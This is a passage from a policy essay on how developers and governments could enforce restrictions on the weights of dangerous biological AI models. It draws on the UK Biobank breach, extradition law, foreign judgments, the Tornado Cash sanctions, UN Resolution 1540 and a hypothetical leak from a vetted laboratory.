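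A fine was more likely in the UK. DW reports that the charity referred itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which can fine British organisations for poor security. The charity also closed its platform to everyone, shutting out more than 20,000 researchers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. It planned to reopen in stages with tighter limits on taking files off the platform. According to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*, the charity was still barring some researchers who had not deleted volunteers' data from their private code repositories.

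A ban on a hospital is harder to evade than Anthropic's ban on an account. An anonymous user can register again under a new name, but a large hospital cannot easily change its identity. Its other scientists may also want the data for years, so they have a reason to watch their colleagues. A developer of a biological AI model could get the same advantage by approving institutions as well as individuals and holding each institution responsible for its staff.

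Ending access is a weaker sanction against someone who already has a copy and doesn't need the next release. Some researchers had downloaded UK Biobank data before the charity began requiring them to work on its platform. The review recommends that the charity get confirmation that they have deleted these copies and audit some of them, which its contracts allow. If a foreign hospital refused to let the auditors in, the charity could do little except end its access.

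### Extradition and foreign courts

A government that wants to imprison someone who is in another country usually needs that country to extradite them. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. Many countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens, and treaties generally cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries and punishable by at least a year in prison. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, makes it an offence to obtain personal data without the data holder's consent, but the only penalty is a fine. That offence alone would not normally support an extradition request, even to a friendly state.

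Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which would make a gating law hard to enforce abroad until other countries had similar laws. The case of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, suggests that prosecutors could sometimes avoid this problem by charging a related crime that both countries recognize, such as fraud. Canadian police arrested her in Vancouver in December 2018 at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the real complaint was about American sanctions on Iran, which Canada did not share. In 2020 a Canadian judge ruled that the conduct could still be fraud under Canadian law. Meng returned to China in September 2021 after reaching an agreement with US prosecutors, before Canada had decided whether to extradite her.

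A scientist who lied to a developer to get model weights might be extradited for fraud, even from a country that has no law on biological AI models. Prosecutors would have to show that the lie caused or risked a financial loss, which is easier when the victim is a bank than a developer giving weights away. Someone who downloaded a leaked copy without lying to anyone would probably not have committed fraud. Even without extradition, an arrest warrant can stop a suspect from travelling, which may matter to a scientist who goes to conferences.

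A developer that wins damages from a user in California for breach of contract may find that the user has no property there. It would then have to ask a court in the user's country to enforce the judgment. The United States has no general treaty that requires foreign courts to do so, but some do under their own laws. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment, partly because an American court had previously enforced a Chinese one. Courts usually refuse to collect another state's fines, however, so BIS could not expect a German or Chinese court to recover an ECRA penalty.

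A developer could improve its chances by requiring arbitration in its access agreement. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Google's AlphaGenome terms rely on California courts instead. Winning in arbitration would bring the developer money but would not retrieve the weights.

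### Sanctioning software that nobody controls

Under IEEPA, the Treasury Department can freeze the American assets of foreign people and organisations and forbid Americans to deal with them. In August 2022 it used this power against Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had laundered hundreds of millions of dollars through it.

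Tornado Cash ran on Ethereum, a public network of computers that no single company controls. Its developers had given up the ability to change or shut down some of its programs, so those programs would keep running for anyone. Six users sued over the Treasury's sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody owned them or could exclude others from using them. The court noted that North Korean hackers could keep using them despite the sanctions. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

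If a Chinese laboratory published the weights of a dangerous genome model, the Treasury could sanction the laboratory, and Americans would have to stop paying it or working with it. But the Treasury could not freeze the copies on other people's computers. The laboratory might still own a copyright or enforce a licence, which would give the Treasury a better argument than it had over Tornado Cash. If the licence let anyone use and share the weights, though, the laboratory would have given up most of its power to exclude people, and the court's reasoning depended on that power.

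US prosecutors tried one of the people behind Tornado Cash, Roman Storm, a developer who lived in Washington state. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. US authorities had not arrested his co-defendant, Roman Semenov, a Russian citizen.

### What Security Council Resolution 1540 requires

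Other states already have some duty to act. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to pass and enforce laws against the making, acquiring or transferring of biological weapons by people or groups acting without a state's authority, and against helping or financing them. Members must also control "related materials", including their export and their transit through the member's territory.

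The resolution defines these materials to include technology that could be used to design or produce such weapons, if relevant international arrangements cover it or national control lists include it. No list appears to include biological AI models. If the Australia Group added them, the United States could argue that every state, including those outside the group, had to control them. A state could reply that it never agreed to the group's lists, and the resolution leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective."

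The resolution also provides no penalty for a state that does nothing. A committee of the Security Council collects reports and helps governments find assistance, but it does not prosecute people or punish states. The resolution is aimed at terrorists and smugglers, so it is poorly suited to cases like Anthropic's, where some of the work had state support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 forbids states themselves to develop such weapons, but it has no inspectors to check whether they comply.

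### A leak from a vetted laboratory

Suppose Congress passes a gating law, and the hypothetical company sends its model's weights to a university laboratory in Germany after completing the required checks. A German student there gives a copy to a friend in a third country, who posts it anonymously.

American officials could investigate the company first, because its records, bank accounts and staff are in the United States. If it had skipped the checks, they could fine it or prosecute the people responsible. It might also face EU fines if it had European customers and the AI Act covered its model. A company that had checked the laboratory properly should have a defence.

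The university would probably cooperate, because it would want later versions of this model and access to other gated models, and would not want BIS to restrict its American supplies. The company could demand an investigation, suspend every user there and, if its contract allowed, inspect their computers. If the company marked each weights file as Google does, it could trace whose copy had leaked. But Germany's constitution generally forbids extraditing German citizens outside the EU, so any prosecution of the student would have to take place in Germany, under German law.

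The friend is much harder to punish. Investigators might not learn the friend's name, and the country where the friend lives might have no law against what they did. Anyone who downloads the posted copy has no contract with the company and may need nothing from it. The US biological weapons offences do not apply to someone who only keeps the file. The website might remove the file on request, as Alibaba did with the UK Biobank listings, but copies already downloaded would remain.
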